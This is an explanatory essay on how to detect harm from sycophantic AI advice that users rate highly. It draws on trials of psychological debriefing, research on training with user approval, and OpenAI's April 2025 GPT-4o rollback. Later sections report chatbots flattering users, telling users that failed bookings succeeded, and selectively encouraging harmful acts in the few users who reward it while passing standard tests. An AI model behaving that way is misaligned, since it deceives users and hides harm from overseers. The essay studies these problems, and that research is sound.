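# Detecting harm from AI behavior that looks helpful to everyone involved

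## The problem and the basic concepts

Conversational AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now bring them private troubles as well as homework and code. Users may rate a system's behavior highly, and its developer may count those ratings as a success, even though the behavior leaves the users worse off than they would have been without it. Detecting such harm is largely a problem of research method. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because some treatments that therapists believed in and clients valued turned out to be useless or harmful when researchers compared people who received them with people who did not.

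For example, a woman cancels on a close friend for the third time, and the friend responds sharply. The woman describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot replies warmly that her reasons for canceling were understandable and that a good friend would have asked how she was doing. She feels better and presses the thumbs-up button. Earlier that day she had partly intended to call her friend and apologize, but she does not, and a month later the two are no longer speaking.

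Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, meaning an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. The woman is fictional, but experiments support the main steps of her story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side became more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers more highly than other participants rated those of a chatbot that disapproved of their actions.

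These experiments mostly measured intentions right after one conversation, so they do not establish whether any friendship suffered. The story does not establish this either, because the woman might never have called anyway, or the advice might have been sound because the friend had treated her badly for years. Some harms that seem likely also fail to appear when tested. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a side-taking chatbot makes people blame the other person more. Among 1,099 people, they found no increase in blame after a single conversation, compared with a neutral chatbot.

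### Who could notice

The user knows more than anyone about her own life, but she rates the answer before its consequences arrive. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how ratings changed after the consequences were known, using a simulated shop. Participants asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and participants gave a second rating. For a chatbot trained to earn good immediate ratings, the average fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64 percent. The model was small and the task artificial. Harm was also easier to detect in the shop than in the quarrel, because buyers eventually learned whether they had got what they wanted, while nobody tells the woman in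 the quarrel that her friend would have accepted an apology.

Developers also train models on the judgments of people paid to compare answers. A paid rater typically sees little beyond the question and the candidate answers. She has no friendship at stake and never learns what happened next. Liang and colleagues point out another weakness in the judgments of both users and raters. Judging how helpful an answer will be requires a forecast, and the answer itself can influence that forecast. A rater may score a reassuring reply highly because the reply led her to expect a good outcome.

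The developer has far more information, but nearly all of it comes from inside the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company examined before releasing a new version of a model: scores on test questions, safety checks, the impressions of expert testers, and small trials with real users that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of these methods tracks what happens in a user's life outside the conversation.

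Developers can also read transcripts, or have software read them, but this has the same limit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the system might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They could mostly rate only the potential for harm, because a transcript often does not show what a user values or what she did afterwards. Some users, however, wrote that they had sent a message the AI had drafted and now regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Approval ratings would not have helped find the potentially harmful conversations, because among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

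The people around the user see the outcome but not the conversation. The friend sees a month of silence and doesn't know that a chatbot played any part in it. In other cases there may be no visible outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment in which people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much time the two groups spent with others, so a friend who only tracked time together would probably have missed this.

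### Worse off than what?

The user, the rater, the developer and the friend do not know what would have happened to the user without the AI's answer. Researchers call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it for an individual, because each person either received the answer or did not.

Without the counterfactual, four outcomes are easy to confuse: no effect, a lost opportunity, slower improvement, and getting worse. Suppose people who have just quarreled with a friend rate how close they feel to that friend from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Many quarrels mend by themselves, so the average will often be higher a month later, whatever the chatbot did. The table gives invented averages for one month later.

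| Outcome (everyone starts at 40) | With the chatbot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 56 | 56 |
| Lost opportunity | 56 | 56, or 65 with better advice |
| Slower improvement | 50 | 56 |
| Getting worse because of the chatbot | 34 | 56 |
| Getting worse despite its help | 34 | 28 |

Slower improvement is the hardest of these for the user to notice. A user whose score has risen from 40 to 50 will truthfully report that things are better since she talked to the chatbot, but she has no way of knowing that she would have reached 56 without it.

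The last two rows of the table show why a user getting worse is not enough evidence of harm. Jarrett (2008) points out in *When therapy causes harm* that a psychotherapy client who declines after starting treatment might have declined anyway, and that the treatment may even have slowed the decline. A count of users who get worse is therefore little evidence of harm unless we compare it with the number who would have gotten worse anyway.

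A behavior with no effect can still be a lost opportunity if it takes the place of something that would have helped. Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, written by researchers who had re-examined trials of suspect treatments, gives the example of DARE, a program in which uniformed police officers teach students about the dangers of drugs and drinking. The evidence suggests that DARE has little effect, yet its budget of millions could have paid for programs that worked. The students were no worse off than if nobody had taught them about drugs, but a better program might have helped them.

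Whether a lost opportunity counts as harm is partly a matter of definition. Jarrett is willing to call a therapy harmful if the client would have recovered faster under a different one. The two are especially hard to separate with AI advice. If the woman would have talked to her sister had she not used the chatbot, the counterfactual includes that conversation, and what looked like a lost opportunity is slower improvement caused by the chatbot. A chatbot could well replace such a conversation. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than users of a neutral one that they had already talked it through enough.

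### How a trial estimates the difference

Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual for one person, but they can estimate it for a group by recruiting a control group of people who are not exposed to the behavior being tested. The control group's results show roughly what would have happened to the exposed group without the behavior, provided the two groups were similar to begin with. People who take their quarrels to a chatbot may be lonelier than people who do not, or may have worse quarrels, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to the chatbot.

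A randomized controlled trial deals with this by assigning people to groups at random. Random assignment tends to spread loneliness, bad quarrels and every other characteristic evenly between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure, and it does so more reliably as the groups grow. Any later difference between the groups is then hard to explain except by the treatment or luck.

Suppose that 200 people who have just quarreled with a friend join such a trial. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to use a side-taking chatbot and the other 100 to go without one. Both groups start with an average closeness of 40. After a month, the chatbot group averages 50 and the control group 56. The chatbot's estimated effect is therefore a loss of 6 points, although a study of the chatbot group alone would have shown a gain of 10.

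Whether a 6-point difference is large depends on how much people's scores vary anyway. Researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and call the result an effect size. If the SD here is 20, the effect size is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 SD. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

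Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction that was small by this standard. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Nobody could notice a shift of that size in a friend or in themselves. How much it matters depends on how many people it affects and how long it lasts.

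Luck remains a possible explanation, since a different 200 people would have produced a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. The usual 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For the trial of 200 people the calculation is

6 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100),

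which gives a range from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. The trial points to harm and leaves it open whether the harm is trivial or substantial. In the live-chat experiment of Cheng and colleagues, where people discussed conflicts from their own lives, the side-taking chatbot lowered willingness to make amends by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.75. The direction is fairly secure there and the size much less so.

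Small trials are easy to misread as showing that a chatbot is safe. With 25 people in each group instead of 100, the interval around the same 6-point loss would run from about −5 to 17, where a negative number means that the chatbot helped. A company could then accurately report that it had found no statistically significant harm, but this would be poor evidence of safety because the interval also includes a loss nearly three times as large as the estimate.

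Claims of harm can rest on equally weak support. Bereavement counseling had a poor reputation among psychologists for years. Jarrett reports that the counseling psychologists Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced this reputation to one unpublished student dissertation, which claimed that 38 percent of clients would have done better without the counseling. This counterfactual claim did not hold up well. The researchers writing in Scientific American later reviewed more than 70 randomized trials of suspect treatments and judged the evidence for grief counseling reasonably credible and favorable. They also found that debriefing after trauma was more likely to harm than to help.

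### Why psychological treatment is a useful comparison, and where it differs

Therapy and AI advice share features that make harm hard to see. Both happen in private conversations about personal trouble, and the person seeking help often leaves satisfied. Jarrett describes a four-day workshop for low-achieving students. The participants reported high satisfaction but then earned lower grades than a control group. Therapists are also sincere, but sincerity does not make them good judges of their own results. The psychologist Michael Lambert and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to predict which of more than 500 patients would be worse off at the end of treatment, and told them to expect about 8 percent. The clinicians identified roughly 3 percent of the patients who did get worse, while a statistical method identified 85 to 90 percent.

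The differences between therapy and AI affect how to search for harm. A therapist sees a limited number of clients, so one therapist's bad habit affects few people. A single AI model repeats the same habit in millions of conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. They found the most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but even one in two thousand would mean 500 in every million. Models also change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a twelve-month trial may report on a version that no longer exists, whereas a school of therapy can keep its methods for decades. In other respects AI is easier to study. The psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy complains, in Jarrett's article, that therapists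 in a trial follow a manual and behave like drivers on the day of their test, so the results may not describe ordinary practice. Developers can run a trial on the same model the public uses. They also have a written record of what it told each user, which researchers studying therapy rarely have.

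## Why people report being helped when they were harmed

Many people who received debriefing after trauma liked it, though the researchers writing in Scientific American judged it more likely to harm than to help. Its best-known form is critical incident stress debriefing, which Jeffrey Mitchell introduced in 1983 for ambulance crews who had been through something terrible at work. It mainly aims to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people keep reliving a frightening event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge for more than a month.

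A debriefing session follows a script with seven stages, listed in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues, 2006). The debriefer explains the goals of the meeting, and participants describe the facts of the event and recall their first thoughts. In the fourth stage, they reconstruct the event in detail, including the emotions they felt. They then describe any symptoms of stress. The debriefer teaches them about these symptoms, gives advice on coping, and closes with information about other services. In a closely related version, the debriefer also asks what participants saw, heard, touched, smelled and tasted, and the emotional stage is usually the longest. Debriefers generally considered anyone who had been through the event eligible, with or without symptoms.

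The psychiatrist Jonathan Bisson used debriefing in the British Army before he decided to test it. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000) traces debriefing's ingredients to older practices, such as treating soldiers close to the front and holding group discussions on the battlefield. Bisson thinks it spread mainly because people wanted to help and anecdotes suggested that it worked. During the 1980s and early 1990s, planners wrote it into standard emergency procedures. Bisson calls it a classic case of an innovation that professionals adopt, the public accepts and institutions make routine before anyone runs a randomized trial.

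The recipients gave little cause for doubt. The table shows four of the earlier studies that Bisson reviewed.

| People who had a debriefing | Their opinion of it | Comparison with people who had none |
|---|---|---|
| 39 Norwegian firefighters after a hotel fire | 38 found it useful | No significant difference in trauma symptoms |
| 62 Australian emergency and disaster workers after an earthquake | 80 percent found it helpful | No evidence of benefit over two years |
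| 21 women after a miscarriage | Average helpfulness of 74 out of 100 | No significant difference at four months |
| Soldiers who dug graves in the Gulf War | Half found it helpful | No significant difference at nine months |

Only the miscarriage study assigned people at random, so the other comparisons are weak evidence about debriefing's effects. They do show that a group can rate a treatment highly even if its members do no better than untreated people.

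### What the randomized trials found

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to either a debriefing, alone or with a partner, or no intervention. An interviewer who did not know who had been debriefed saw 110 of the patients three and 13 months later. At 13 months, 26 percent of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Bisson's thesis, which analyzes the trial with slightly different numbers, gives 26 and 11 percent. If debriefing had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 9 times in 100. Of the debriefed patients who gave an opinion, 52 percent called the session "definitely useful", and they did no better than the others.

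A second trial followed people for longer. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, report on 106 people who were admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. About half had a one-hour debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident, and the others had none. Three years later, the researchers reassessed 61 of them. The debriefed patients reported more psychiatric symptoms, pain and difficulty in everyday life.

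On a scale of intrusive memories and avoidance, the debriefed and control groups as a whole did not differ significantly at three years. The difference appeared among people whose scores in hospital had been in the top quarter. Those who were not debriefed recovered to about the same level as everyone else, while those who were debriefed still had symptoms. This is worrying because these patients most needed help, but the finding is based on only about 17 people, and the debriefed ones had more severe injuries. Six people in the debriefed group (20 percent) also had major chronic health problems, compared with one control (3 percent). An hour of conversation is unlikely to cause chronic physical problems, so the debriefed patients may have had worse injuries in ways that the severity scores did not capture. Adjusting for those scores weakened some of the differences but did not remove them.

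Sijbrandij and colleagues ran a larger trial in Amsterdam, with 236 survivors of assaults and accidents. They split debriefing into two parts to find out which mattered. One group relived the event and its emotions but was taught nothing about symptoms, another received the teaching without the emotional stage, and a third had no debriefing. PTSD symptoms declined in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Among people who were already jumpy, sleepless or otherwise highly aroused, those who had the emotional session had more symptoms six weeks later than those who had no debriefing. This was the only one of several subgroups tested that showed a difference, and the difference did not last to six months. It does resemble the Oxford result, though, and it is plausible that asking highly aroused people to relive the event keeps them aroused when they would otherwise have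 begun to calm down.

Pooling the results of several trials gives a more precise estimate than a single small trial. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) did this in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the figures below, a positive number means that debriefed people had more severe PTSD symptoms.

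| Time after the event | Difference in SD | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 months | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6–13 months | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

All three estimates are in the direction of harm, but only the middle interval excludes zero, and barely. A difference of 0.26 SD would put the average debriefed person at about the 60th percentile of symptom severity in the control group. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop and that services should instead screen for symptoms and treat people who have them.

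### What defenders of debriefing say

Defenders of debriefing object that these trials tested the wrong form of it. Mitchell developed his method for groups of emergency workers, who share an experience and can support one another, and he later argued that debriefing belongs within a larger program of care. Mayou and colleagues acknowledge that their patients were alone and unprepared, and that their sessions were shorter and less structured than group sessions, which last at least two to three hours.

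This fairly limits what we can conclude from the trials, but it is not evidence that the group method works. Bisson points out that Mitchell's 1983 description allowed for individual sessions, and that many practitioners used debriefing as a single, stand-alone treatment. Studies of group debriefing are also mostly discouraging. After a plane crash in Amsterdam, 46 police officers had a group debriefing by Mitchell's method and 59 did not, for operational reasons. The two groups had similar rates of PTSD symptoms at eight months, and at 18 months the debriefed officers were more likely to be on edge. Emergency workers who attended a debriefing after a mass shooting in Texas reported less depression and anxiety than those who did not, but attendance was voluntary and the study had results for only 29 people.

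In *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, researchers showed 64 students a distressing video of paramedics at a road accident. Half, chosen at random, then had a group debriefing, while the others had tea and biscuits and talked among themselves. A month later, the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or trauma symptoms. A video is much milder than a real disaster, so this result does not settle how group debriefing affects rescue workers.

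Perhaps the sessions came at the wrong time, or there were too few of them. *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006), the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's summary of the Cochrane review, mentions a trial of 77 people in which those counseled within ten hours did much better than those who waited more than 48 hours. That comparison cannot show that early counseling is better than none, because late counseling might have made people worse. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found low-certainty evidence of some benefits from longer treatment, but advised against offering such programs to everyone who has been through a traumatic event.

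The objection to the burn trial is stronger, because the debriefed patients were worse off at the start despite random assignment. Their burns covered 6.3 percent of the body on average, compared with 4.2 percent in the control group, and more of them had thought they might die. The person recruiting patients also held the list of random assignments, which could have influenced who entered which group. When Bisson adjusted for burn size and initial symptoms, debriefing no longer significantly predicted trauma symptoms at 13 months. He concluded that debriefing most likely had a neutral effect. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review included this trial, so the imbalance probably also affects the pooled estimate for 6 to 13 months.

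Even if the apparent harm is not real, the trials give good reason to think that a single individual debriefing does not prevent PTSD. They also give weaker but still serious reason to suspect that it harms some people, especially those who are already very distressed.

### How recovery can hide harm

A treatment can slow people's recovery even if they all get better. Suppose two groups start with an average distress score of 60 out of 100, and everyone within a group changes by the same amount. A few months later, the average is 35 in the treated group and 28 in the untreated group.

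Improvement with treatment: 60 − 35 = 25 points

Improvement without treatment: 60 − 28 = 32 points

Cost of the treatment: 32 − 25 = 7 points

As in the quarrel example, the people treated notice only that they have improved. Their therapist also sees every client improve, although each has recovered over a fifth less than they would have without the treatment.

The problem is almost as hard to see when people vary in how much they change. If individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 95 percent of the treated group still improve, compared with 98 percent of the untreated group.

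Debriefing is also hard to judge from experience. In the Amsterdam trial, the average PTSD score of people who had the emotional session fell from 19.9 to 10.2 in about six months. The control group's average also fell, from 17.7 to 9.6, so anyone who credited the session with the improvement would have been mistaken.

Recovery does not explain every good rating, however. In the burn trial, the debriefed patients' average score for intrusive memories and avoidance rose from 16.3 to 19.5 over 13 months, while the control group's fell from 15.4 to 9.6. Yet about half of the debriefed patients who gave an opinion called the session definitely useful. They may have valued the conversation itself. In the miscarriage study, 71 percent of the debriefed women felt they had been given a chance to talk about their feelings, compared with 29 percent of the others. People who say a session helped may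 mean that they valued being listened to, which is a real benefit but not the one debriefing was supposed to provide.

### Other sources of false impressions, and whether they apply to AI

*Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (Lilienfeld et al., 2014) describes 26 ways in which a useless treatment can seem effective. It traces them to four broad habits of mind: trusting that things are as they appear, noticing mainly what confirms one's beliefs, seeing a cause wherever one event follows another, and overestimating one's own influence. Users and developers of AI systems have these habits too, but how far each of the 26 sources of error applies to AI depends on what people use the system for and who is judging it.

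Natural recovery, which produced the false impression in the worked example, is often rapid after trauma. Bisson cites a study of victims of nonsexual assault in which 65 percent had the symptoms of PTSD after one week, 37 percent after a month and 15 percent after three months. Many of the quarrels, low moods and worries that users bring to chatbots also pass without help, so it is hard for users to tell whether the chatbot's advice made a difference. The problem is much smaller with a computer program that will not run. Broken code does not fix itself, so if the program runs after the user makes the suggested change, the change probably fixed it. Users can therefore judge an AI system's coding help more reliably than its personal advice.

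Regression to the mean can look like recovery even when nothing lasting has changed. Distress goes up and down, and people tend to seek help when it is unusually high. Later it will probably be closer to their usual level. Suppose that a man's distress varies around an average of 40, and he opens a chatbot on a night when it reaches 60. If the correlation between his scores a week apart is 0.5, his expected score a week later is

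40 + 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 50.

He has improved by 10 points without any help, and his usual level is still 40. This is probably a larger problem for AI than it was for debriefing. Debriefers saw people because an event had happened, whatever their symptoms, whereas chatbot users choose when to talk, even at three in the morning. A developer can make the same mistake by selecting the most distressed users, changing the model and measuring them again. Their average would probably improve even if the change did nothing.

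The Oxford trial shows how a control group accounts for regression to the mean. Patients with high initial scores would tend to score lower later simply because the researchers had selected them for scoring high. But this applied to the debriefed patients as much as to the controls, so it cannot explain why only the controls recovered.

People also tend to value what they have put effort into. Someone who has paid for months of therapy, or relived an accident in front of a stranger, has a motive to believe that it was worthwhile. The same may be true of the students in Jarrett's example who were satisfied with their four-day workshop. This justification of effort should matter little when someone asks a free chatbot a quick question, but it could matter a good deal to a user who has spent a year confiding in an AI companion, since admitting that it did her no good would mean admitting that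 she wasted the year. Developers are also prone to it when they judge a feature they have spent months building.

Finally, people who drop out of a treatment also drop out of view. Return to the treated group whose average fell from 60 to 35, and drop the assumption that everyone changed equally. Suppose instead that 80 out of 100 people fell to 30, while the other 20 fell only to 55 and stopped coming. The therapist sees the 80 who stayed and concludes that the treatment brings people down to 30. The true average is

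(80 × 30 + 20 × 55) ÷ 100 = 35.

People dropping out of a study can mislead researchers too. The study of assault victims began with 51 people, and only 15 remained at nine months. None of the 15 had PTSD, but that is little evidence about the 36 who had left.

A user has this problem if she relies on enthusiastic reviews by people who kept using the product, but not if she judges her own experience. The problem is serious for developers, because people who stop using a chatbot usually leave no record of why. The error can also run in the opposite direction from the one in therapy. A lonely man who makes friends may no longer need an AI companion, while another who has become dependent on it returns every day. The remaining users would then be lonelier than those who left, and the product could look more harmful than it was. To find out which error they are making, developers have to follow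 up with everyone who started using the product, including those who left.

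## How AI training and release tests reward what users like

Clients' gratitude can mislead a therapist into keeping a useless treatment. Approval ratings, such as a thumbs-up, can have a larger effect on an AI system, because developers may use them to train it. If users like a harmful behavior, training can make it more common.

A chatbot's developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Human preferences usually enter after that, when raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which can score answers that no rater has seen.

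Many preference models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, the warm answer ends up about 0.85 points ahead, whether they chose it because it was right or because it was pleasant.

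The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also limit how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this compromise: the new probability of an answer is proportional to

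old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

### How an approval signal can change the winner

In the earlier example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to cancel on her friend. Suppose the chatbot can give an accurate answer or an agreeable one, and the developer combines two scores for each answer. The main score comes from careful raters, and the approval score predicts whether users will press thumbs-up. The numbers are invented.

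| | Accurate answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Approval score | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Combined score, with approval counting for 20 percent | 1.70 | 1.42 |
| Combined score, with approval counting for 50 percent | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The agreeable answer wins once approval counts for more than 37.5 percent, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

Training can turn a small lead into a large change in behavior. Suppose the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 20 percent of the time before this stage, and β is 10. Training then lowers that rate to about 1.5 percent if approval counts for 20 percent, but raises it to about 65 percent if approval counts for half.

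Preference models sometimes favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others, so training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy.

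They suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people tend to like answers that repeat their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are especially risky, because the rater is always the person who asked.

Sycophancy may start before preference training, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

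*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found this behavior common even in models trained only to predict text, so the two studies disagree about when it begins. Either way, a developer probably could not eliminate sycophancy just by leaving out preference training. Neither study shows what happens when a company adds its own users' approval ratings to the training of a commercial chatbot, as OpenAI did in 2025.

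### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This matches the worked example, but OpenAI's account does not give how the reward signals were weighted or isolate the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings signal contributed.

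The release tests gave little warning. Scores on OpenAI's test questions, including those about behavior, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. Users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

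Experienced staff also talk with each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that the new model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because users returned to it more often. In both accounts, favorable user data outweighed the staff's concerns.

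OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that launching the update was "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

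An A/B test that assigns users at random is a randomized controlled trial, so OpenAI had a tool that the promoters of debriefing lacked for years. But OpenAI used it to measure how users reacted to the chatbot, not what happened in their lives.

The case also differs from debriefing in who noticed the problem. Many debriefers and the people they treated believed in the treatment, but researchers' measurements contradicted them. At OpenAI, some testers had doubts, but the company trusted its measurements instead. This doesn't show that developers should generally trust their experts over their data. The clinicians in Lambert's study predicted almost none of the cases in which patients got worse, and testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. When testers are uneasy, it is better to delay the launch until somebody has tested their suspicion, for example by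 counting how often the old and new versions take the user's side in the same set of quarrels.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavior problems even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' judgments, to let some users try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

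OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. A later rating can reflect consequences that take time to appear, but it can still be misleading if the user's problem improved on its own.

### Other attempts to learn from users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another case of training on approval, outside OpenAI. Researchers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions and tested it on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Moderate training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 percent, and aggressive training by 28 percent. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are often poor judges of whether a conversation helped them. The aggressively trained version also began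 to end conversations unnecessarily.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict approval can therefore give high scores to flattery and farewells. The engineers did not use predicted thumbs-ups directly as a target for reinforcement learning. They used them only to help rank candidate answers for another stage of training.

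The preference model trained on user traffic rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but in an A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The engineers now treat preference rates above 65 percent as a warning. This safeguard is sensible, but it protects engagement, which they measure over a single week. It would not reveal a chatbot that people keep returning to although it does them no good.

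In earlier simulations, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, language models played the users and gave a small model thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users could not see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use or violence and approved of answers that encouraged the user to give in, which the model began to do after only a few rounds of training.

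The researchers then assumed that most users would disapprove of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave the other users appropriate advice, which earns more approval than treating everyone alike. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behavior.

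Safeguards helped only in part. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

These results show that training on approval can make a model selectively harm some users, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers made the susceptible users easy to identify, although the effect persisted when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible. The study also included no real users, and its models are now several generations old.

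### Ratings given after the consequences

Another approach is to collect the ratings later. In the simulated shop described earlier, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings left many buyers disappointed. Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot with a method they call hindsight simulation. During training, a language model plays a customer who takes the chatbot's advice and decides what to buy. The model then simulates the result of the purchase before judging the chatbot's service.

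Suppose the customer wants an 8K television and none is available. If the customer rates the chatbot immediately, it can earn a high score by falsely claiming that one of the televisions is 8K. If the rating is made with hindsight, the claim does not raise the score, because it cannot change what the television can do. The table compares the two chatbots in the experiment with human participants.

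| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on A/B tests, because participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at first. A test based on immediate approval would have given little reason to prefer the more honest one.

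Hindsight simulation is harder to apply to personal advice. The researchers had a list of every product's true features, but no such list exists for a friendship. A language model would have to guess how the friend would respond to an apology, and training would favor advice that worked on the imagined friend. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real multi-stage situations may need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also does not show what would have happened otherwise.

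### What OpenAI has tested since

OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. That October, it introduced a test of whether ChatGPT's answers break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. The commercial reasons to train on users' approval remained. In December 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to make "better use of user signals".

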